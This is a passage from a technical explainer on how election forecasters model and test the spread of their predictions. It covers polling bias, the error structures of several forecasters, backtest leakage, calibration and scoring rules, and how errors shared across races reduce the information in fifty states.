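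Assuming that the polls were biased towards the Democrats lowered Clinton's projected support in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin at the same time, and moved a substantial number of electoral votes. Han and Gelman's team concluded that a forecast such as an 80% chance of a Democratic victory can depend heavily on the assumption that the bias is centred at zero, which cannot be checked against the polls. They shifted the centre by less than half the average absolute bias in that year's state polls.

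The adjustment was also smaller in states where the economy and past votes favoured the Democrats, although the assumed bias was the same everywhere. The researchers consider this undesirable because the outside forecast determined where a polling error would count.

Their proposed remedies include allowing a bias that is not centred on zero and using information from earlier elections. Using earlier elections is difficult because subtracting the previous election's bias has often made polling averages worse. Past results may be more informative about individual states. In a comment under the 2024 article, Gelman reports that a state whose presidential polls are biased towards one party is likely to show the same bias at the next election. The Economist's model left this out on the assumption that pollsters try to correct such errors.

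### The Economist's models in 2020 and 2024

The spread a model predicts can depend a good deal on judgement, as The Economist's 2020 model shows. Heidemanns and colleagues started with a polling error of 3 points, based on historical data, and then checked whether the model's output looked reasonable for the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016 and for the first months of 2020.

Gelman (2021) reviewed the result in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*. The final model allowed the polls to be wrong about Biden's support by up to roughly 3 points in either direction. On the eve of the election, it gave him a 97% chance of winning and between 51.5% and 57.3% of the popular vote. He won with 52%. The model forecast 54% for him in both Michigan and Wisconsin, and he received 51% in each. The national result was inside the interval, but Gelman wrote that the error was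 at the high end of what his team had expected.

One result near the edge of an interval is weak evidence that the interval was too narrow, but for 2024 the team still allowed for more non-sampling error. Gelman told a reader that about 2.5 points of uncertainty about the national polling bias remained even on election day. He did not say whether that was a standard deviation or a margin of error. If it was a margin of error, the spread would be about half as wide as if it was a standard deviation.

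### FiftyPlusOne's error model

FiftyPlusOne replaces much of this judgement with a record of its own past errors. Its forecasts combine polls, expert race ratings and "fundamentals", such as a seat's past votes and the candidates' fundraising. To build the record, it reran the whole system for every congressional election since 2006, once a week from about 155 days before the election until the day before. This produced about 100,000 errors, each for one seat in one week.

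FiftyPlusOne stored each error with the year, chamber, region, days remaining, number of polls, how much the three components differed, and the system's uncertainty estimate at the time. A second model then divides the errors into six terms.

| Term | Races that receive the same error in a simulation |
|---|---|
| National | Every House and Senate race |
| Chamber | All House races, or all Senate races |
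| Region | All races in one region |
| State | House races in one state |
| Cluster | House districts with similar age, income, education, urbanisation and racial composition |
| Race | One race only |

Each term has its own standard deviation, which depends on the date. Two numbers describe it, a level on the eve of the election and a rate of growth with the square root of the days left. One way to write such a curve is

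standard deviation = *a* + *b*√*t*.

With invented values of *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.2, the standard deviation is 2 points on election eve, 3 points 25 days earlier and 4 points 100 days earlier.

The race term instead starts from the system's existing uncertainty estimate for that seat. The error model multiplies this estimate by a factor that is larger where polls are scarce or where polls, fundamentals and ratings disagree.

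For a single race, the variances of the terms add as in the formula at the start of this section. If the standard deviation were 2 points for the national term, 1 point each for the chamber, region, state and cluster terms, and 3 points for the race term, the total would be √(4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 9), or 4.1 points. The split between the shared terms and the race term affects the chance of winning a majority, but not the chance of winning one seat.

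The 100,000 errors contain far less information than 100,000 independent errors would. Forecasts of one seat in consecutive weeks have nearly the same error, and every race in a year shares one national error. The ten elections from 2006 to 2024 therefore provide only ten values for estimating the national term. FiftyPlusOne accounts for this by fitting the errors with a Student-t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of elections.

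This rule has a mathematical basis. If errors are normally distributed around zero and a forecaster estimates their standard deviation from ten past errors, the next error divided by that estimate follows a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. A 95% interval must therefore extend 2.23 estimated standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96, making it 14% wider. The extra width allows for the possibility that the ten past errors were unusually small.

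### Silver Bulletin and Decision Desk HQ

Silver Bulletin's model also adds shared and individual errors in each simulation, including a national error, one for each state, one for each race, and errors for demographic groups. A simulation might therefore underestimate Democrats among Hispanic voters and overestimate them in the Northeast. The state error is new in 2026. The model also widens the forecast for a race that has few polls, many undecided voters or disagreement between the polls and the fundamentals.

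Earlier versions of the model combined the two parts of the national error, drift and Election Day error. After separating them, Silver Bulletin concluded that the national picture now settles earlier in the campaign than it used to, so its 2026 forecasts allow for less drift.

Silver Bulletin also made the tails thinner because there have now been more elections without huge outliers. FiftyPlusOne's rule has a similar effect, since each election adds a degree of freedom. But a run of ordinary elections is weak evidence about rare events. If a polling disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any one election, there is a 70% chance of seeing none in eighteen elections, about the number in the model's Senate data.

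In its example of a 3-point lead, Silver Bulletin suggests that a 5-point margin of error might suit a well-polled Senate race on the eve of the election. That margin applies to the lead and converts to a standard deviation of 1.3 points in two-party share, half of what past Senate polls imply. The 10-point margin, which Silver Bulletin associates with distant elections and sparse or contradictory data, converts to 2.6 points, very close to the historical figure. The example is only an illustration, and fundamentals can make a forecast more accurate than the polls alone, but they would have to remove much of the polls' error to justify the 5-point margin.

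Decision Desk HQ's *2026 Forecast Methodology* describes a much simpler approach. Decision Desk HQ, which reports election results, first estimates the margin *M* from fundamentals and polls, and then calculates

chance of winning = Φ( *M*/*σ* ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The single *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's past out-of-sample errors. As documented, a race with twenty polls and a race with none therefore have the same spread, and the spread doesn't depend on the time left. It is probably too wide for the first race and too narrow for the second. The training data start in 2016, so out-of-sample errors can come from at most four elections, 2018 to 2024.

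Decision Desk HQ then averages this probability with the price on betting markets, which implicitly changes the spread. If the estimated margin is 4 points and *σ* is 6, the formula gives 75%. Giving a market price of 60% a weight of 30% lowers this to 70%, the same as the formula would give with a *σ* of 7.5. The published probability no longer corresponds to a stated distribution of the vote, so an analyst who wants to check the spread needs the figures from before the averaging.

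| | FiftyPlusOne | Silver Bulletin | Decision Desk HQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the model's errors | Elections since 2006 | Mainly Senate races since 1990, House and governor races since 1998 | Elections since 2016 |
| Effect of time left | Every shared term grows with the square root of the days left | Separate drift term that falls to zero | None described |
| What widens the spread for one race | Few polls, disagreement between components | Few polls, many undecided voters, disagreement between components | None described |
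| Shape of the errors | Student-t | Slightly fat tails | Bell curve |
| Errors common to several races | National, chamber, region, state, cluster | National, state, demographic | National |

### Backtesting and leakage

All three forecasters rely on the errors their models would have made in the past. These errors are useful only if the backtest uses only information available at the time. Statisticians call the use of later information leakage, and FiftyPlusOne's staff call it "time-traveling".

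FiftyPlusOne explains its procedure with a forecast for the 2018 midterms as of July 2018. The model receives the polls and fundraising reports available by then, the expert ratings as they stood that day, and the results of earlier elections. These are enough for the central estimate. To set the spread, the procedure first forecasts each election from 1998 to 2016 using earlier data. The errors in those forecasts determine the weights of the components and the width of the 2018 forecast. FiftyPlusOne then repeats the whole process for every week of every election from 2006 to 2024.

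The earlier forecasts are essential because a model's errors are too small on elections it has already learned from. For example, a forecaster could use AAPOR's figures for the average signed error of polls, in points of margin, and correct each year's polls by subtracting an average of those errors. One version of the backtest averages all five elections from 2016 to 2024, and the other averages only the elections before the one it is forecasting.

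| Year | Error in the polls | Error left after subtracting the average of all five years | Error left after subtracting the average of earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.1 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −2.6 | −3.2 |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Root mean square | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The correction appears to reduce the typical error from 2.7 points to 2.1, but only because the average for 2018 includes the results of 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. Without that information, the correction does not reduce the error. A forecaster who trusted the first backtest would predict a standard deviation of 2.1 points when the typical error is 2.7.

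A model fitted to a small number of elections typically has smaller errors on those elections than on new ones. In a linear regression with *k* coefficients and *n* elections, the typical error is the true noise multiplied by √(1 − *k*/*n*) on the fitted elections and by about √(1 + *k*/*n*) on similar new ones. With three coefficients and ten elections, the factors are 0.84 and 1.14, so a spread based on the fitted elections would be about a quarter too narrow for new ones.

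Even when a backtest holds back later data, modelers can use what they remember about past elections. FiftyPlusOne gives the polls extra weight when they disagree sharply with the model's other components in a heavily polled race, and explains that this helped the model predict Democratic Senate victories in Republican states in 2012. The 2012 backtest used no later data, but whoever chose the rule knew how those races had ended. A few such choices can make the past errors, and so the predicted spread, too small.

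FiftyPlusOne concedes this and says that only future elections can prove the model's ability. It has published its raw backtests and disclosed two small exceptions to its rule. Each is a table of weak prior assumptions that is the same for all test years and contains no election results. It also froze the model's code on 20 July 2026, two weeks before publishing its first forecast, so the November midterms were the first election whose results could not have influenced the design.

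## Comparing predicted spread with actual misses

After an election, an analyst can compare a model's predicted spread with its actual misses. In the eight invented races from the table of errors, the forecasts missed by −3, −3, +1, −5, −4, +2, −2 and −6 points of margin, where a minus sign means that the forecast understated the Democrat. Suppose three models produced these same central forecasts, each with a bell curve around them, but the first had a predicted standard deviation of 2 points in every race, the second 4 points and the third 10 points.

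### Average miss and standardised errors

The quickest test uses the ratio between the average absolute value of a bell curve and its standard deviation. If a model is well calibrated,

Σ|*e*| / *n* ≈ 0.8*σ*,

where *e* is the error in a race, *n* the number of races and *σ* the predicted standard deviation. The eight errors average 3.25 points in size. The 2-point model implied an average of 1.6, the 4-point model 3.2 and the 10-point model 8.0. The misses were therefore twice as large as the 2-point model implied, almost exactly what the 4-point model implied, and less than half of what the 10-point model implied. For a model with fat tails, the ratio is lower than 0.8.

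Most models state a different spread for each race, and an overall average then hides where the misses fell. A 4-point miss is ordinary in a race where the model stated 5 points and large where it stated 2. Dividing each error by the predicted standard deviation for that race puts all the errors on one scale:

*z* = *e* / *σ*

root mean square of *z* = √( Σ*z*² / *n* )

In race 8, the forecast missed by −6 points, which gives a standardised error of −3 for the 2-point model, −1.5 for the 4-point model and −0.6 for the 10-point model. Over many races, the root mean square of these errors should be close to 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. A value above 1 means the stated spread was too narrow, and a value below 1 means it was too wide. Here the values for the three models are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.36.

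The number is also a rough guide to how much to widen the predicted spread, since 1.8 times 2 points is 3.6 points, the root mean square error of the forecasts. Leaving out race 8, the worst miss, lowers the 2-point model's value only to 1.6, so its problem is not due to that race alone.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside intervals of a stated probability. For a bell curve, the 50% interval extends 0.67 standard deviations on either side of the forecast, the 80% interval 1.28 and the 95% interval 1.96. If a forecaster publishes simulations instead, the 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The table shows how many of the eight results fell inside each interval.

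| Interval | Expected if calibrated | 2-point model | 4-point model | 10-point model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 95% | 7.6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Coverage below the stated probability suggests the intervals are too narrow, and coverage above it suggests they are too wide. A model whose 80% intervals contain every result has done no better than one whose intervals contain 80% of them.

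The three intervals help detect different faults. All eight results fell inside the 10-point model's 95% intervals, but if the races are independent, a well-calibrated model's 95% intervals would cover all eight about two times out of three. The 50% intervals are much better for detecting a predicted spread that is too wide, because a calibrated model's would cover all eight only 1 time in 256. The 95% intervals are better for detecting a spread that is too narrow or tails that are too thin.

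Coverage is easy to game. A forecaster could publish 80% intervals that run from 0 to 100% in four races out of five and are so narrow in the fifth that they almost always miss, and coverage would be about 80%.

### Where results fall in the predicted distribution

The histogram test uses the whole distribution instead of a few intervals. For each race the analyst works out the fraction of the predicted distribution that lies below the actual result. With simulations, this is the share of simulated results that were lower than the real one. With a bell curve, and with errors recorded as forecast minus result, it is

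*u* = Φ( −*z* ).

In race 8 the 4-point model gives *u* = Φ(1.5), or 0.93, so the Democrat did better than in 93% of the outcomes the model predicted. If the model is well calibrated, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a histogram of *u* across many races is flat. Statisticians call *u* the probability integral transform, and Gneiting and Katzfuss recommend its histogram for checking calibration in practice in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (2014). Eight races are enough data for at most four bars.

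| Position of the result in the predicted distribution | Expected | 2-point model | 4-point model | 10-point model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third quarter | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Highest quarter | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The 10-point model's results all lie in the middle half, which is typical of a spread that is too wide. The 2-point model's results lie mostly at the ends. The 4-point model passed the earlier tests of coverage and root mean square, but five of its eight results are in the highest quarter and none are in the lowest, because the forecasts understated the Democrat in six races.

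### Scores that reward calibration and sharpness together

None of the tests so far measures sharpness. Ben, the forecaster who issued the same wide forecast in every race, would pass all of them. Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. To do this, an analyst can use a scoring rule, which combines calibration and sharpness in one number. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, a paper on economic forecasting that uses the same approach, calls a rule "proper" if it encourages forecasters to state what they really believe. Under a proper rule, forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hiding their uncertainty.

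The log score looks up the height of the predicted curve at the actual result. Analysts usually report the negative logarithm of that height, so that lower is better. For a bell curve it has two parts:

negative log score = ln( *σ*√(2π) ) + *z*²/2

The first part penalizes the model for the width of its distribution, regardless of the result, and the second penalizes it for the size of its miss, measured in the model's own standard deviations.

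The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses distances instead of heights. If *X* and *X*′ are two independent random draws from the predicted distribution and *y* is the result,

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|.

The first term is the typical distance between a simulated result and the real one. The second subtracts half the typical distance between two simulated results, which stops the score from punishing honest uncertainty too heavily. An analyst can calculate both terms directly from a model's simulations. For a bell curve there is an exact formula:

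CRPS = *σ* × [ *z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2*φ*(*z*) − 1/√π ],

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve. The answer is in points, and for a forecast with no spread at all it equals the absolute error.

For forecasters who publish only intervals, *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) uses the interval score. For an 80% interval, the score is the interval's width plus, if the result falls outside, ten times its distance from the nearest end.

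| Average over the eight races | 2-point model | 4-point model | 10-point model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log score | 3.24 | 2.71 | 3.29 |
| CRPS, in points | 2.34 | 2.10 | 2.85 |
| Interval score for the 80% interval, in points | 15.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 |

The 4-point model scores best on all three, and the 10-point model scores worst even though its intervals contained every result. The 10-point model spreads its probability over so many outcomes that it gives little to any of them. If it puts a candidate ahead by 3 points, its 80% interval runs from a 10-point defeat to a 16-point victory. Its probability curve peaks at 4% per point of margin, compared with 10% for the 4-point model. The 4-point model's curve was higher at the actual result in every race except race 8, where it had 3.2% and the 10-point model had 3.3%. If the races are treated as independent, the eight results together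 were about 100 times more likely under the 4-point model than under the 10-point model.

The 10-point model's spread is too wide and the 2-point model's is too narrow. The 10-point model's log score consists of 3.22 for width and 0.07 for misses, while the 2-point model's consists of 1.61 for width and 1.63 for misses. Their totals are so close that if the forecast for race 8 had missed by 7 points instead of 6, the 2-point model would have finished last on the log score.

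The 2-point model scores clearly better than the 10-point model on the CRPS, because the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to a large miss, whereas the log score grows with the square of the miss. An analyst who cares most about rare, very large misses will prefer the log score, and one who doesn't want a single race to decide the comparison will prefer the CRPS. The choice belongs in the rules written before the election. Recording the same errors in two-party share would halve the CRPS and lower every log score by 0.69, so scores are comparable only between models scored in the same units on the same races.

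### What each fault looks like

The table lists the pattern to expect with many races. The last two faults are the easiest to miss.

| Fault | Root mean square of *z* | Coverage of 80% intervals | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals too narrow | Above 1 | Below 80% | High at both ends |
| Intervals too wide | Below 1 | Above 80% | High in the middle |
| Forecasts lean to one side | Can be close to 1 | Can be close to 80% | High at one end |
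| Right on average, wrong for thinly polled races | Close to 1 | Close to 80% | Nearly flat until the analyst splits the races |

Intervals are often too narrow because a model accounts for sampling error but not bias. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023) estimated the 2020 presidential vote in each state from several unrepresentative samples. These included a survey of 2,492 people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and two samples of Twitter users whose votes a language model had guessed from their profiles and posts.

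| Sample | People | Root mean square error, in points of margin | Results inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 2,492 | 9 | 84% |
| Twitter, ten posts each | 4,453 | 6 | 65% |
| Twitter, five posts each | 29,276 | 10 | 14% |

The smaller Twitter sample gave the most accurate estimates, but the Mechanical Turk estimates had much better coverage. The largest sample had the worst coverage because the extra people narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. The samples also differ in kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but Cerina and Duch also found that larger samples reduced coverage in simulations of biased selection. In *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026), a model that ignored the bias in its survey was tested on simulated data with known turnout for every group, and its intervals contained the truth at most 6%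 of the time.

If forecasts lean to one side, most of their errors have the same sign. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data*, averaged the final week's polls in 44 states and compared the averages with the certified results. The averages consistently overstated the Democratic margin and picked the wrong winner in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. An average alone has no predicted distribution, but if any model had centred its forecasts on these averages, nearly all the results would have fallen on the same side of its distributions. Widening the distributions would have improved coverage, but the results would still have fallen on that side.

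As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues estimated each state's typical polling bias from 2016 and 2020 and removed it, which gave the right winner in all 44 states. They made the calculation after the election, although they used a method published in 2023. Morris's tests on Senate races suggest that such corrections often fail.

In the eight-race example, the 4-point model's mean standardised error is −0.6. If the races were independent and the model had no lean, that mean would have a standard error of 1/√8, or 0.35, so −0.6 is suspicious but could still be due to chance.

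In another invented example, a model forecasts fifty races and assigns each a standard deviation of 3 points of two-party share, much as Decision Desk HQ does with its single *σ*. The errors actually have a standard deviation of 2 points in the 25 races with many polls and 4 points in the 25 with few polls, so the model's figure is too small for the thinly polled races.

| Races | Root mean square of *z* | Expected coverage of 80% intervals |
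|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.05 | 80% |
| 25 with many polls | 0.67 | 95% |
| 25 with few polls | 1.33 | 66% |

The overall coverage is perfect although the model is wrong about every race. The pooled 50% and 95% intervals cover 54% and 93% of the results, but no one would notice such small differences in fifty races. The only reliable check is to split the races by number of polls and test each group. The turnout study similarly reported coverage separately for simple groups of voters and for groups defined by two characteristics at once. For the two-characteristic groups, which are harder, the 90% intervals covered 77% of the true values in a model without a correction for who answers surveys and 90% in a model with it.

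Races can be grouped by number of polls, office, days before the election or closeness. An analyst who tries many groupings after seeing the results will find a group that looks badly calibrated by chance, so the groups should be few and chosen in advance.

### How little eight or fifty races can settle

Even a perfectly calibrated model's 80% intervals can contain well over or under 80% of results in a small sample. If *n* races are independent, the number of results inside the intervals follows a binomial distribution, so the coverage rate has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*), which is 14 percentage points for eight races and 6 for fifty. The table shows the range that would contain a perfectly calibrated model's coverage rate about 95% of the time.

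| | 8 races | 50 races |
|---|---|---|
| Results inside 80% intervals | 5 to 8 | 35 to 45 |
| Root mean square of *z* | 0.52 to 1.48 | 0.80 to 1.20 |

The 2-point model fails both tests on the eight races. A calibrated model's 80% intervals would contain three or fewer of the eight results about 1% of the time, and the root mean square of its misses, each divided by the stated standard deviation, would be 1.8 or higher about 0.1% of the time. The 10-point model passes the 80% coverage test but fails on its root mean square of 0.36, because a calibrated model would get a value that low only 0.2% of the time. The 4-point model passes both tests, but so would a model that stated any standard deviation between 2.4 and 6.9 points. Even with fifty races and errors of the same typical size, the acceptable range would run from 3.0 to 4.5 points.

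Coverage is less sensitive than the standardised error because it records only whether a result fell inside the interval, not the size of the miss. Suppose a model states a spread a quarter too narrow. Its 80% intervals would cover 66% of results in the long run, but in a set of fifty races they would still cover between 35 and 45 about a third of the time. The root mean square of its standardised errors would fall in the acceptable range about one time in six. However, the ranges in the standardised error row assume normally distributed errors, and the root mean square varies more when errors have fat tails.

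Races in the same year share part of their error, so fifty of them contain less information than these calculations assume, and the real ranges are wider.

### FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts in 2020

Cerina and Duch also scored FiveThirtyEight's state-level forecast of the 2020 presidential election as a benchmark for their own estimates. They reported that its 90% intervals for the Trump-Biden margin had a coverage of 0.88. About six results fell outside the intervals, compared with the five expected from a calibrated model, so the intervals look about right. The same coverage would suggest that the model was slightly too cautious if these were 80% intervals, and too confident if they were 95% intervals.

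On average, the forecasts overstated Biden's margin by 4 points, and their root mean square error was 5. The average lean therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the squared error (4² out of 5²), although both figures are rounded. Coverage was still good, even though the misses mostly went one way, because the intervals were wide enough to contain the result in most states despite this lean. Cerina and Duch got a root mean square error of 3 points by adding the true national swing since 2016 to each state's 2016 result. That method requires knowing the election result, but its smaller error confirms that the forecast's main problem was common to the states.

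Every result for a candidate's own share fell inside its 90% interval, a coverage of 1.00. If the intervals were calibrated, this would happen about 0.5% of the time in 50 independent races. The intervals for the shares therefore seem too wide, but those for the margin do not. One possible reason is that the simulations let both candidates' shares rise or fall together more often than they really do, which widens the intervals for the shares but not for the margin. Because a model can be calibrated for one quantity and not another, an analyst should test the quantity that people will use.

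### Events rated once in 10,000 elections

A few dozen state races are too few to test the far tails of a distribution, but there are 435 House elections every two years. *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2023) examined the model that political scientists had used for decades to study these elections. The model uses no polls and predicts the Democrat's share from the previous result, incumbency, whether both parties are running, and whether the district is in the South. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and it is fit separately to each election year. The figures below come from *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024), which supersedes the first paper and revises some of its counts.

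The data cover 14,710 district contests from 1954 to 2020. The researchers forecast 10,778 of them, leaving out the first election after each redistricting, and gave each forecast a 99.99% interval. They expected about one result to fall outside its interval, but 58 did, including ten in a single year. The 2023 version reported 61 and said that events the model rated as once in 10,000 elections happened almost every year.

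One such surprise happened in the 22nd district of Texas in 2006. Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader, had regularly won there by 35 points or more. During the campaign he was indicted and resigned, too late for his party to put another name on the ballot, and the Democrat beat a Republican write-in candidate by more than 8 points. A miss of that size would be practically impossible if errors followed a bell curve.

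Ebanks, Katz and King replaced the bell curve with a fat-tailed Student-t distribution on the logit scale. Their estimated degrees of freedom never exceeded about 6. With six degrees of freedom, errors beyond the bell curve's 99.99% limits are about 30 times as common as under a bell curve with the same standard deviation. They also added a national swing that moves every district together, and assumed that the effects of incumbency and the other predictors change little within a decade. Each district kept its own persistent lean.

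They tested both models on elections that they had held out of the fitting:

| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Results outside 99.99% intervals, out of 10,778 (about 1 expected) | 58 | 0 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals for single districts | Below 95% in almost every year | 95.1% on average |
| Elections in which the median seat fell outside its 95% interval, out of 27 (1.35 expected) | 20 | 0 |

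The median seat is the middle one when House seats are ranked by the Democrat's vote share, so the party that wins it controls the House. The old model treated the districts' errors as independent, which made its intervals for this seat much too narrow. The new model's intervals were on average 1.4 times as wide as the old model's for a single district and 5 times as wide for the median seat.

The *Supplementary Appendix* (2023) tests which parts of the new model matter by removing some of them. The old model's intervals contained the median seat in 25% of elections. Changing only the shape of the errors raised this to 40%. Keeping the bell curve but adding the national swing and the stable effects raised it to 64%. The full new model's intervals contained the median seat in 100% of elections.

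Another check used conformal inference, which builds intervals directly from the errors of earlier forecasts and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. These intervals covered about 95% of results, and the new model's intervals did about as well. The last check concerned the probability that a district would be competitive, meaning that the Democrat would get between 45% and 55% of the vote. When the old model put that probability at 45%, 55% or even 65%, fewer than 35% of the contests were competitive. The new model's probabilities were close to the actual frequencies.

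The evidence against the old model is overwhelming, since chance can't plausibly explain 58 results where one was expected. The evidence for the new model is good but has limits. Its 95% intervals covered the median seat in all 27 elections, which would happen 25% of the time if the intervals were exactly right and more often if they were too wide. To test this, the researchers left out one election at a time and fitted the model to the others, so the forecast for 1974 could draw on later elections. They report no material difference between leave-one-out and strictly forward forecasts wherever they could run both. They also tried several other distributions and features and kept the ones that performed best on these same elections, so the results used to test the model had already influenced its design. Their data end in 2020, so the House elections of 2022, 2024 and 2026 are a cleaner test.

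## Errors that races share: why fifty states are not fifty tests

The acceptable ranges for eight and fifty races assumed independent errors. To see how much of a year's error was in fact common to its races, an analyst can split the mean square error into two parts. The shift is the average signed error. The scatter is the average squared distance of the errors from that shift. In the eight-race example, the shift is −2.5 points of margin. Subtracting it from each error leaves −0.5, −0.5, +3.5, −2.5, −1.5, +4.5, +0.5 and −3.5, whose squares add up to 54. So

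mean square error = shift² + scatter

13 = 2.5² + 6.75.

Nearly half of the squared error came from the shift. Separating the shift from the rest of the error requires signed errors, and forecasters often publish only unsigned ones. For example, Call the Map's *Prediction game results* gives the site's own 2026 forecast an average miss of 6.2 points of margin in close races. That figure could come from a forecast that leaned towards one party everywhere or one that missed in both directions.

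### Two models with the same spread

Suppose two models both predict a standard deviation of 4 points in each of the eight races. The first treats the errors as independent. The second combines a national error, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a separate error for each race, with a standard deviation of 2.65 points, which gives the same total because 3² + 2.65² ≈ 4². Over many elections, both models would have the same coverage and the same root mean square of standardised errors in individual races.

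They differ in how far they expect the average error to stray from zero. The separate errors partly cancel in an average, but the national error does not:

independent errors: 4/√8 = 1.4 points

shared errors: √( 3² + 2.65²/8 ) = 3.1 points

A shift of 2.5 points is 1.8 standard deviations under the first model, which would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. Under the second model, it is 0.8 standard deviations, and that happens 43% of the time. With fifty races, the standard deviation of the average is 0.6 points under the first model, so a 2.5-point shift is practically impossible. Under the second, it is still 3.0 points.

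The national error also makes coverage vary from year to year, even though the second model is perfectly calibrated. The table shows how many results would fall inside its 80% intervals on average.

| National error that year, in points of margin | Results inside 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 6 | 37% |

Averaged over many elections, 80% of results fall inside the intervals. In a single election with fifty races, anywhere from about 13 to all 50 results inside the intervals would be compatible with good calibration, compared with 35 to 45 if the errors were independent.

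Within one election, a calibrated model will make fewer mistakes than its probabilities imply if the national error happens to be small, and more if it happens to be large. The test that Ebanks, Katz and King give in *forecasts for all US House and Senate seats in the 11/3/2026 election* therefore works only over many elections. They tell readers to group events by the probability their model gave them, such as 10%, 20% or 30%, and check that the events in each group happened about that often. They add that a model that makes no mistakes was underconfident, and one that makes too many was overconfident.

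### The effective number of races

The loss of information has a simple formula. Suppose *n* races each have an error with variance *σ*², and any two of the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the sum contains *n* terms of *σ*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *ρσ*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = ( *σ*²/*n* ) × ( 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* )

With *m* independent races, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of races:

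*m* = *n* / ( 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* )

When a single national term causes the correlation, *ρ* is the national variance divided by the total variance. In the second model this ratio is 9/16, or 0.56, so fifty races provide as much information about the average error as 1.75 independent races.

| Correlation between races | 8 races | 50 races | 435 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50 | 435 |
| 0.10 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
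| 0.25 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.56 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.8 |

No matter how many races there are, the effective number of independent races can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between races' errors. Adding all 435 House districts to a set of state races therefore does little to show whether a model's national error term is the right size.

Past polling errors give a rough idea of the real correlation between races. AAPOR's average signed errors for 2016 to 2024 have a root mean square of 2.8 points of margin. The bias in Senate races has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points of share, or 5.3 of margin. If the two figures describe the same kind of error, shared error accounts for 2.8²/5.3², or 28%, of the variance, and fifty races are equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones. The figures come from different years and different sets of offices, so this is only an order-of-magnitude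 estimate.

The formula applies only to the average error. Fifty races still provide 49 independent pieces of information about how the errors scatter around the shared shift. One election can therefore show whether the race-specific part of a model's spread is right to within roughly 20% either way, but it provides little information about the national part.

### Testing whole elections

A fair test compares the real election with complete elections simulated by the model, in which the shared errors are already present.

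1. Before election day, save the simulated elections, each with a result for every race.
2. Choose a few statistics, such as the shift, the scatter, the coverage of the 80% intervals and the number of seats each party wins.
3. Treat each simulated election as if it had really happened. Subtract its results from the model's central forecasts and calculate the statistics.
4. Calculate the same statistics for the real election and find where they fall among the simulated values.

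If only 1% of the simulated elections have a shift as large as the real one, either the real shift was very unlikely or the model's shared error is too small. This test requires simulations that keep the results of all the races in each simulated election together. If a forecaster publishes a separate list of simulated results for each race, in no common order, an analyst can test the races individually but not the shared error.

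The table applies the test to the eight races, using bell curves for both models.

| What happened in the eight races | How often with independent errors | How often with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A shift of 2.5 points or more in either direction | 8% | 43% |
| A scatter of 6.75 or less | 15% | 64% |
| At least seven results inside the 80% intervals | 50% | 61% |

The errors had a larger shift and less scatter than the first model predicted. Neither result is unlikely enough to rule that model out, but the eight errors together are about three times as likely under the second model.

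An analyst who wants a single number can use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the whole set of errors against the model's full covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix lists the variance of every race and the covariance of every pair. If *e* is the column of errors,

*D*² = *e*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *e*.

For a calibrated model, *D*² averages *n*, the number of races. When the errors are independent, *D*² is the sum of the squared standardised errors. When they are correlated, *D*² is smaller for patterns of errors that are more likely under the model. Suppose two races both miss by +4 points. With independent errors, *D*² is 2.0, equal to its average. Under the shared-error model it is 1.3, because races are likely to miss in the same direction. If one race misses by +4 and the other by −4, *D*² is still 2.0 under the independent model but 4.6 under the shared-error model. If the shared-error model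 is correct, *D*² would be at least that large only 10% of the time.

For the eight races, *D*² is 6.5 under the first model and 8.3 under the second, both close to the expected 8. But *D*² can look normal even when the national error is large. With fifty races, a national error of 9 points, which is three standard deviations in the second model, adds only about 9 to a *D*² that averages 50 and typically varies by 10. Reporting *D*² alongside the shift is therefore safer than reporting it instead of the shift.

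### FiveThirtyEight in 2020, with correlated states

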